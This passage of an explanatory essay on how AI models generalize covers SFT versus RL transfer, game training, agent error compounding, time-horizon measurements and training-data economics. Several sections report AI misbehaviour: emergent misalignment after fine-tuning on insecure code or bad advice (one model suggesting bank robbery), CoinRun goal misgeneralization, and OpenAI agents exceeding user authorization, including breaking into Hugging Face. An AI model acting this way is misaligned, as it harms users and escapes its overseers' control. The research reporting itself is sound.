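| Navigation in text, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in pictures, correct steps | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced strong negative transfer. A score of 1.3% is almost certainly worse than guessing, so the model probably kept answering "north" where the new rule required "left", though it may still have known how to follow a route. Reinforcement learning improved every score, but by only about three points in the card game. The contrast in the study's title therefore reflects the sharp drop in scores under supervised fine-tuning more than any large gain from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement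 learning also needed a short period of supervised fine-tuning first, to teach the model to answer in a stable format.

Models trained to copy examples don't always do worse than models trained by reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that filtering the training examples can narrow the gap, and cites evidence that small models that copied a stronger model's solutions sometimes reasoned better than those trained by reinforcement learning.

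### Does mathematics make a model better at other things?

Chu and colleagues changed the rules within a task, whereas Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training on mathematics improves performance on other kinds of tasks. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a pre-trained model with no fine-tuning, and trained copies of it only on mathematics problems. One copy learned to reproduce a larger model's correct solutions. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

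| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

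Both methods made the model much better at mathematics and planning. The model trained by copying got worse at most of the other tasks, while the one trained by reinforcement learning improved at all of them. Huan and colleagues saw the same pattern in more than 20 models that other developers had trained for reasoning.

They summarise transfer in an index. For each group of tests, they average the relative gains over the base model, then divide by the average relative gain in mathematics:

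transferability index = average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics × 100%

For everyday language tasks, reinforcement learning has an index of 29%, but this depends heavily on CoQA, where a rise from 10 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%. The other three language tests improved by about 8% on average, and without CoQA the index would be about 5%. A very low starting score inflates the relative gain, so the separate scores are more informative than the index.

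Reinforcement learning may do less damage than copying because, as Huan and colleagues found, it changes the model's probabilities for the next word much less. This makes sense, since the model practises on text it was already likely to write, while copying trains it towards another model's style. Huan and colleagues also measured how far the network's internal activity moved. On mathematics, it moved 8.5 units under reinforcement learning and 19.2 under copying, but on everyday language tasks the figures were 36.9 and 38.2. Those last two figures are too close to explain why the two models performed so differently on everyday tasks.

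The experiment has a passive control, the untrained base model, but no active control. A base model continues text, so it often does badly on a test simply because it doesn't answer in the expected form. Any training that rewards correct answers may fix that. Measuring how much mathematics in particular contributed would require an active control, in this case a copy of the base model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else.

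Studies that train copies of a model on different subjects can use those copies as controls for one another. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, but helped little with logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a copy trained on logic problems reached about 97% on a logic test, while copies trained on other subjects mostly levelled off at around 30%.

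Transfer can also work in only one direction. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on puzzles helped with mathematics but not with programming. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which training on mathematics raised puzzle scores by 13.35% but lowered programming scores by 3.23%. Training on programming lowered mathematics scores by 3.31%. The order of training also matters. In *When Domains Interact*, a model that learned science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one that learned only science.

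### Games as training for language models

Training on chess seems to improve other skills more in language models than in children. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that a model trained on chess improved on a mathematics competition and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles such as working out who lives in which house. It improved on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning on chess, whether the reinforcement learning that followed used chess, mathematics or programming. Chess itself may have helped, or the model may have learned to reason at length before answering.

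The same study compared mixtures with roughly the same total number of examples, which is a better control. For example, one model trained on 5,000 mathematics and 5,000 programming problems, and another trained on about 3,300 each of mathematics, programming and chess. The model trained with chess scored higher on programming, even though it saw fewer programming problems.

*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that models trained on games improved by 21.8% in algebra, although they did poorly at the games. The improvement can hardly have come from skill at the games, so the training must have changed something else, perhaps how carefully the models worked or how they presented their answers.

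The strongest recent result comes from *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), in which models learned to play games from the results of a search rather than only from wins and losses. The search ranked the possible moves and showed what each would lead to. After this training, a small Qwen model won 45% of the time at games it had not trained on, up from 15%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The benefit varied between models, and playing legally or writing longer chains of reasoning was not enough to produce it.

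The gain in unfamiliar games is good evidence of transfer, because comparing moves by their consequences is useful in any game. The gain in mathematics is harder to interpret, because the model was again a base model with no other fine-tuning. Unlike a ten-year-old who takes up chess, a base model hasn't had years of practice at answering questions, so almost any exercise in working towards a correct answer might help it.

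### New competence or easier access

Such training may give a model new competence, or it may make it easier to use what pre-training had already supplied. Several findings support the second explanation. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), other researchers have found that base models can already check their work and abandon a failed approach, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. Wang and colleagues recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning in a Qwen model by starting its answer with a short cue such as "Alright". Since that word contains no mathematics, it presumably works by making the model continue as a careful solution in its training data would.

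The uneven transfer between subjects supports the same conclusion. The subjects that improved after training on something else were mathematics, programming and science, which are all common in pre-training data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's loss at the end of pre-training predicted its performance after extensive reinforcement learning, first in chess and then in mathematics. The mathematics result is early evidence because the experiment used only one small model design, with a billion parameters.

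*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can also create new abilities by combining simpler ones. Researchers often test this by giving a model many attempts at a problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training had only made old abilities easier to reach, the base model should catch up with the trained model given enough attempts.

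A calculation shows why the results are hard to interpret. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 60% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the base model has a 62% chance of at least one success, so the training seems to have added nothing new. But if the problem takes 30 steps, the base model succeeds about once in a billion attempts, while the trained model still succeeds 21% of the time.

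In both cases, training improved the same steps by the same amount. Whether the result counts as a new ability depends on how long the problem is and how many attempts are allowed. We wouldn't say that someone who has just learned the rules of chess already knows how to play a brilliant game, even though she could in principle find every move by chance.

The two kinds of improvement should transfer differently. A habit of checking one's work is useful in programming as well as in mathematics, while a new technique for solving equations is useful only where there are equations. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training raised the planning score from 10.7 to 65.4 but the medical score only from 37.6 to 40.2. One would expect this if the model had learned to work through problems without learning any medicine, although the very low starting score in planning may also reflect trouble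 with the format.

### The two students

To illustrate a related problem, Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming, in which contestants race to solve short, well-defined problems. The first practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The second practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career.

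Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so. Developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train on all of them. He suspects they also choose what to train on with public tests in mind, which would explain why models do well on tests and then make basic mistakes at work. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when it fixes that, it brings back the first.

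When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered only that such students have "it". The comparison therefore has the same weakness as comparing chess players with other people: the second student probably does better because she was more able from the start. The example shows that a contest result is weaker evidence of general ability when it took more practice to achieve. It doesn't show that the first student's 10,000 hours harmed him, or that he would have had a better career if he had stopped after 100.

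Researchers could test these two claims separately on models. To find out whether long practice is harmful, they could give copies of one model different amounts of competition training and train a control copy on varied software projects for just as long. They would then test all the copies on work that no developer had trained a model for, such as maintaining an unfamiliar program for several weeks. If the scores rise at first and then fall as competition training continues, practice has made the model narrower. If they keep rising as fast as the control copy's, the analogy does not hold for models.

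Testing the claim about evidence requires comparing models that do equally well in competitions after very different amounts of practice. If Sutskever is right, those that needed less practice should do better on the unfamiliar work. The evidence so far is mixed. When Huan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, its programming score on LiveCodeBench rose by 11 points, which counts against the idea that narrow training always improves only the skill being trained. But the training was brief by commercial standards, and LiveCodeBench consists of competition problems, so the result doesn't show whether the model became better at programming work outside competitions.

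### When bad code leads to bad conduct

Training a model on a narrow task can have surprisingly broad effects on its behavior. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

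*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in two controls, where the model trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The code in the second control was just as insecure, so the effect must have had to do with harming a user who hadn't asked for flawed code.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about cars, a model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused the effect, although a reward contains far less information than a written answer. This suggests that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour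 that a weak signal could activate.

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation by breaking down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and checking which became more active after the harmful training. One of those that did responds to text by or about toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They conclude that the training makes the model adopt a "toxic persona". *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four other models to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of a model's answers misaligned.

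Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that harmful training changes a model's general character. Before the harmful training, they compared the model's internal representations of 822 prompts with those of the training prompts. After training, the model tended to answer more maliciously when a prompt was closer to the training prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance predicts any single answer less well than the figure suggests. For three of the four kinds of training data, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer badly.

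Their experiments with the form of the data are harder to explain away. When they changed the form, such as by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. Models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice changed internally in nearly the same direction, but a model trained on insecure code changed in an almost unrelated direction.

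These results are evidence against a single mechanism that makes a model evil in every situation. Personas could still be involved, because a model might take on a character more readily in situations that resemble those where it learned the character. The experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a feature are still the best evidence about causes, while Li and colleagues' work better predicts where the harm will appear.

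### Why dispositions may spread further than skills

Skill at chess requires a lot of information, such as thousands of familiar patterns, that training on mathematics doesn't supply. A disposition, or tendency to behave in a certain way, requires much less if the model can already produce the behaviour. Pre-training data includes helpful experts, careless advisers and villains, and the model can imitate all of them, so fine-tuning only has to make one kind of answer more likely. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, the choice between helping and harming a user is an element that almost all conversations share.

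The broad change may also be easier to learn than the narrow one. "Give harmful advice" is a simpler rule than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", and both fit a training set that contains only bad medical advice. The chess beginner also chose the simpler rule when she concluded that she must never lose her queen.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* tested this explanation. The researchers could train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally only if they penalised it for changing its answers on other subjects. The broad solution fitted the training data better than this narrow one and was less sensitive to small disturbances. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict emergent misalignment, so a strong inductive bias towards broad rules can be hard to notice.

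Examples that contradict the broad rule weaken the effect, as expected. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on equal amounts of bad advice and ordinary conversation, and only one became noticeably misaligned, giving harmful answers 18% of the time. Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect after it had appeared. A model trained on insecure code stopped giving malicious answers after training on about 200 harmless examples, far fewer than it would need to learn a skill like chess.

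## Acting over many steps in new environments

An agent's actions partly determine the situations it faces next, so small errors can lead it away from those it learned to handle. In chess, for example, a mistake can put a player in a kind of position she has never had to play. A model that answers exam questions, by contrast, gets the same second question whatever it wrote for the first.

### How small errors add up

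Suppose a task takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, observes that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

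An agent that can recover from its errors succeeds more often. Suppose it still errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any harm. Only 0.1% of steps then cause lasting damage, and the agent again succeeds 90% of the time. In this example, learning to repair mistakes raises the success rate as much as making a tenth as many. How much an agent can repair depends on the task. In chess, a club player can often still draw after losing a pawn, but usually not after losing her queen.

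Errors can also make further errors more likely. If a mistake leads the agent into an unfamiliar situation, its 99% success rate no longer applies, because that rate was measured in familiar ones.

### Copying an expert

This problem is worst for a learner that only imitates. A driving program trained on recordings of a good driver has thousands of examples of staying in the middle of the road but hardly any of steering back to the middle, so it has little to copy once it drifts towards the edge.

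Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let ε be the learner's error rate in situations the expert meets, and T the number of steps. Then

extra mistakes ≤ ε × T²

The square appears because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and it can lead to errors on up to T steps. With an error rate of 1% and no recovery, a learner takes on average 0.5 wrong steps in a task of 10 steps and 37 in a task of 100, so making the task ten times longer produces about 70 times as many wrong steps. This is a worst case, since many tasks allow even an error-prone learner to recover.

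A year later, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert marks the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains with these corrections added to its data. This cycle then repeats. If the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, the extra mistakes grow only in proportion to T. In a kart-racing game, a program trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off the track, and more laps didn't help because they were all much alike. It stopped falling off after 15 rounds of corrections and retraining.

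DAgger needs an expert to give the right action in many bad situations. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this expert, because the agent practises in the situations its own actions cause. AlphaZero learned from its own mistakes in this way. However, an agent that practises in one environment gains experience of only that environment.

### Levels held out from training

For an agent, the counterpart of average loss on new cases is average return in new environments, where the return is the total reward the agent collects in one attempt:

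generalization gap = average return in training environments − average return in new ones

Researchers in reinforcement learning long trained and tested agents on the same games, which hid this gap. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure it. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program can generate as many levels as anyone wants. The table gives the percentage of levels that two kinds of network completed.

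| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| no limit | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

All these agents practised for 256 million steps, so their experience differed in variety but not in amount. An agent that had nearly mastered its 100 training levels still failed a third of the new ones. In a second game, where the agent saw only the part of a maze around it, the gap between training mazes and new ones was still 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes and closed only somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000.

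Cobbe and colleagues also found that standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large parameters, helped, but that adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more. This is probably because random actions take the agent into situations it would not otherwise reach, much as DAgger's learner strays from the expert's route. Procgen, a set of 16 such games that Cobbe and others released in 2019, gave similar results, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in some games.

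These numbers are outdated because they come from small networks trained from scratch, whereas most current agents start from a pre-trained model. The testing method has stayed more relevant than the results.

### Situations the agent could never have visited

New levels from the same generator test only one kind of novelty. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides the situations in a game into three groups: those the agent meets when it follows its own policy, those it could have reached by acting differently, and those that the rules cover but no sequence of actions could produce. The chess boards with 15 knights belong to the last group. Situations in this group make a strict test because the agent could never have reached them in training, so the tester can rule out memorization without seeing the training records.

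Researchers rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so they could alter it. The player walks along the lines of a grid, avoids five enemies and scores the first time it covers each stretch of line. In one test, they marked one stretch as already covered before the game began. This brought the level slightly closer to completion, yet the trained agent's score fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

When researchers marked up to four stretches or moved the player's starting point, the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered a single stretch. The altered games were still playable, since agents trained on those two versions scored 77% and 90% of the original agent's score in the ordinary game. The original agent also consistently overestimated how well it would do from unfamiliar situations, so its value function did not indicate that it would fail.

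Training for longer made the agent slightly worse at the altered games. Starting each training game with 50 random actions nearly doubled its score in them. The study covers only one game and one type of network, but as with CoinRun, varied practice mattered more than additional practice of the same kind.

### Unfamiliar games, software and homes

Agents built on pre-trained models cope with much more. GPT-6 Astra learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 without instructions and did not need thousands of levels of each. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own figures, and the tasks are less new than the games because pre-training data contains a great deal about common software.

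Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from the training data. The model did better the more homes it had trained in, and with about 100 it did roughly as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes. It needed far fewer homes than the 10,000 levels used in games, probably because it had also learned from text, pictures and other robots. The company acknowledged that the robots still often made mistakes.

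Office work is harder to test because a program can't always check the result. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

### Occasional and reliable success

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. METR pays skilled people to do each task, times them, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure task difficulty in human time, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

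In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness. The two figures for GPT-5 imply that b is about 0.8. If the curve held for very short tasks, the agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort it.

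The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents may fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute a task would take a person, as they would if errors were independent. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. Its actual 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so it failed short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts. One reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR found that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails a task every time lacks a skill or takes the wrong approach, rather than having bad luck over many steps.

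METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, puts the model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives a figure of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. If that is a 50% horizon, and 50% horizons are still four to six times as long as 80% horizons, Astra's 80% horizon is only about one working day.

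A tenfold rise in the horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This also makes the 30-second figure for GPT-5 very rough.

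METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the answer. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole. The November update added more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

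OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work also show uneven results. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautions that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

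From such records, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He concludes that the well-known charts of time horizons are wrong about real work. METR measured 4 hours for Mythos Preview, 15 times his figure for OpenAI. Part of that gap arises because METR times people it hires who are new to each project. Naam himself cites an estimate that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside the company. The rest of the gap still supports his conclusion, because OpenAI's researchers were using newer models.

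### Policies and plans

An agent in a new situation can choose an action in two ways. A learned policy computes the action directly from what the agent observes. A planner uses a model of the world to predict what each action would lead to, and picks the action with the best predicted outcome. Shannon's chess engine plans with the rules of chess as its model, and AlphaZero combines planning with a learned policy.

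Planning makes it easier to change the goal. The girl who took up antichess kept her knowledge of the moves and reversed only her goal. A pure policy for chess has no separate goal to reverse, so it would have to learn again from new games.

The weakness of planning is that the model's errors also compound. If each one-step prediction is right 99% of the time, a prediction 100 steps ahead is right only about 37% of the time. Because a planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, it may also pick one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. Replanning after every action limits the effect of these errors, since each new observation replaces a prediction.

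The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents could do without such models, because the world is its own best model and a robot can keep looking at it. Many later agents have handled a wide range of tasks without an explicit model.

### The theorem that general agents contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which can achieve enough different goals must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not anyone built one into it. The agent's input includes a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "go to the door, then open it, then find the engineer", or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best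 possible agent would.

The proof recovers the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often pushing a certain door opens it. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives, that the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes or that it opens more than k times. The agent must commit to one alternative with its first action. If the door opens 70% of the time, a competent agent prefers "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70. We can therefore learn the probability from the agent's choices alone, by finding the k at which its preference switches.

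If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 14 percentage points with 11 sub-goals and 4.5 points with 101. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,001 sub-goals must still have a model accurate to about 4 points. The formula gives no useful limit for n = 1 because, as a second theorem shows, an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities.

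The researchers also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem applies only if the environment has a finite number of states, the agent observes everything relevant, the probabilities stay constant, and every state can be reached from every other. A chess game doesn't meet the last condition, because pawns never move back. The model may also miss rare events, since an agent can do nearly as well as possible without knowing about them. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

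The theorem also covers new goals in one environment, not new environments. Earlier work showed that adapting to changes in the environment requires knowledge of causes, and that predicting what follows each action is not enough. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still fail where the CoinRun agents failed.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model, and that this removes a main reason for training agents without one. The first conclusion follows from the theorem, given its assumptions. The second is less certain, because training a policy directly might be the easiest way to acquire the model.

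### Running past the coin

An agent can use an accurate model of the world to work out how to reach a goal, but not which goal to pursue. In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent earns the same reward in training whether it learns to get the coin or to reach the end. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

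Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It differs from the failure in Amidar, where the agent could no longer play competently, and from a badly designed reward, since CoinRun always rewarded the agent for getting the coin. In another of the team's games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and there were always more chests than keys during training. When keys outnumbered chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

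The CoinRun agent may not have a goal at all, only a learned habit of moving right while avoiding danger. To show that its goal is to reach the end of the level, one would have to check whether it turns back when the path there leads left. In either case, the agent can miss the coin.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. This fix is effective, but the designer must first notice that the coin's fixed position makes the goal ambiguous. Training gives no warning of this, because the agent earns full reward whether it has learned to seek the coin or to go to the place where the coin always is.

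### Whether capabilities generalize further than goals

In 2022, Nate Soares argued that this pattern is general and that AI systems' capabilities will generalize further than their goals as the systems become more capable. He reasoned that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, and that the same methods of reasoning work for almost any purpose. But nothing outside training corrects a wrong goal this way. An agent whose learned goal is to reach the end of the level gets no sign of an error when it misses the coin. Soares's main example is human evolution. Humans were selected for leaving descendants, and they became capable enough to fly to the moon, but they also use contraception.

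The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training, because evolution shaped people's learning process through the genome and couldn't directly adjust what each person learned during life. Training adjusts the model's behaviour directly, and developers can keep correcting the model when it does something unwanted. This difference weakens the analogy, but developers can't correct what a model does in situations that nobody checks.

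Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that goals should generalize further than capabilities. It is usually easier to judge a result than to bring it about. A chess beginner, for example, can recognise a checkmate that she couldn't have forced. Language models also learn a lot from ordinary text about what people value. A model may therefore be able to recognise a good outcome in areas where it can't yet achieve one.

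The CoinRun agent had no such knowledge, and nobody could tell it in words to get the coin, so it is weak evidence about how agents that understand instructions will behave. But an agent can know what people want without acting on it, and the emergent misalignment experiments show that a little fine-tuning can make a model's behavior worse or better across many subjects.

The dispute is hard to settle because there is no common scale for how far skills and goals generalize. CoinRun shows that an agent's skill can generalize when its goal does not, but not that this usually happens. OpenAI has measured one current form of the problem, in which an agent given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its user authorized. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after its agents had broken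 into Hugging Face, so it measures a fault the company already knew about.

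## Whether broad training data can replace generalization

When an agent fails at a new kind of task, the company that trains it doesn't have to make it generalize better. It can add thousands of examples of the task to the training data, and then the task is no longer new. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes this as the AI companies' bet on office work. The argument runs as follows:

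1. Most of the valuable tasks in office jobs are common ones that many people do.
2. Companies can add common tasks to the training data.
3. They pay for the training once and spread the cost over billions of uses.
4. Poor generalization therefore need not limit what AI systems achieve.

Patel imagines a person who has to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because they would be old before they started work and could then handle only one project at a time. A model can read all of that code during training, and its copies can then work on any number of projects. So although models need far more data than people do, this matters less commercially than one might expect.

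Even if all the premises are true, the model still has to generalize to new cases of the tasks it was trained on. No two companies have the same accounts, so a model trained on bookkeeping has to handle new accounts every day, just as the ChessBench network had to handle new positions in almost every game. Broad training data could at most remove the need to generalize to tasks unlike any in the data.

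### When training for a task pays

Write C for the cost of adding a task to the training data, v for the profit each time the model does the task, and n for the number of times it does so. Training for the task pays if

n > C / v

Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model to write a certain kind of legal filing, with most of the money paid to lawyers who write examples and grading criteria. If each filing brings in $10 more than it costs to produce, the training pays for itself after a million filings, and after a billion it has cost one cent per filing.

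Training a model is harder to justify for a task that only one workplace needs. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel accepts that, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to train the model again for each laboratory and each small task, whereas a new technician can learn the task from a colleague. If a laboratory checks 20,000 dots a year and saves 50 cents on each, it loses money if the training costs more than $10,000 a year.

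### How much of a job is common

How much this limits AI depends on how much of a job consists of such local tasks, which Patel thinks varies by job. He names bank tellers and travel agents as jobs that were predictable enough for older technology to take over. Software engineers, by contrast, deal every day with problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He has also estimated, without measuring it, that a worker does a hundred things a day that require judgment and knowledge of the particular workplace.

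Suppose he is right about the hundred tasks, and training covers 95 of them. One person could then do the remaining five for each of 20 such jobs, which would save a lot of labor even though the AI can't do any of the jobs alone. But this works only if the AI can identify the five tasks it can't do. Otherwise someone has to check all hundred. The agent that played Amidar consistently overestimated how well it would do in unfamiliar situations, so we can't assume agents have this ability.

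People can also supply some local knowledge in writing. Patel has complained that a model starts to make good suggestions on an essay after about four paragraphs of his corrections, then loses everything it learned about his style when the session ends. The blogger thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that Patel had put in only a fraction of the work that could go into such tools. Notes help with anything a person can put into words, such as a preference for short sentences, but they probably help less with recognising a macrophage.

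### Practice without quick feedback

The second premise is that companies can get the data, but Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most tasks they can't. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Reed argues that programming is unusual because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other work, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A model trained that way would learn to write plausible remarks about a position without learning to win from it. Better sample efficiency would not help, because nobody has recorded the data the model would need.

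AlphaZero is a partial answer to this, since the rules determined who had won and it could produce its own data. Companies can do the same for any task they can simulate and grade. According to Reed, the company Mechanize says each of its training environments takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one observed failure in a model. He finds this discouragingly slow, but at that rate 1,000 engineers could fix about 50,000 failures a year. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing can afford that.

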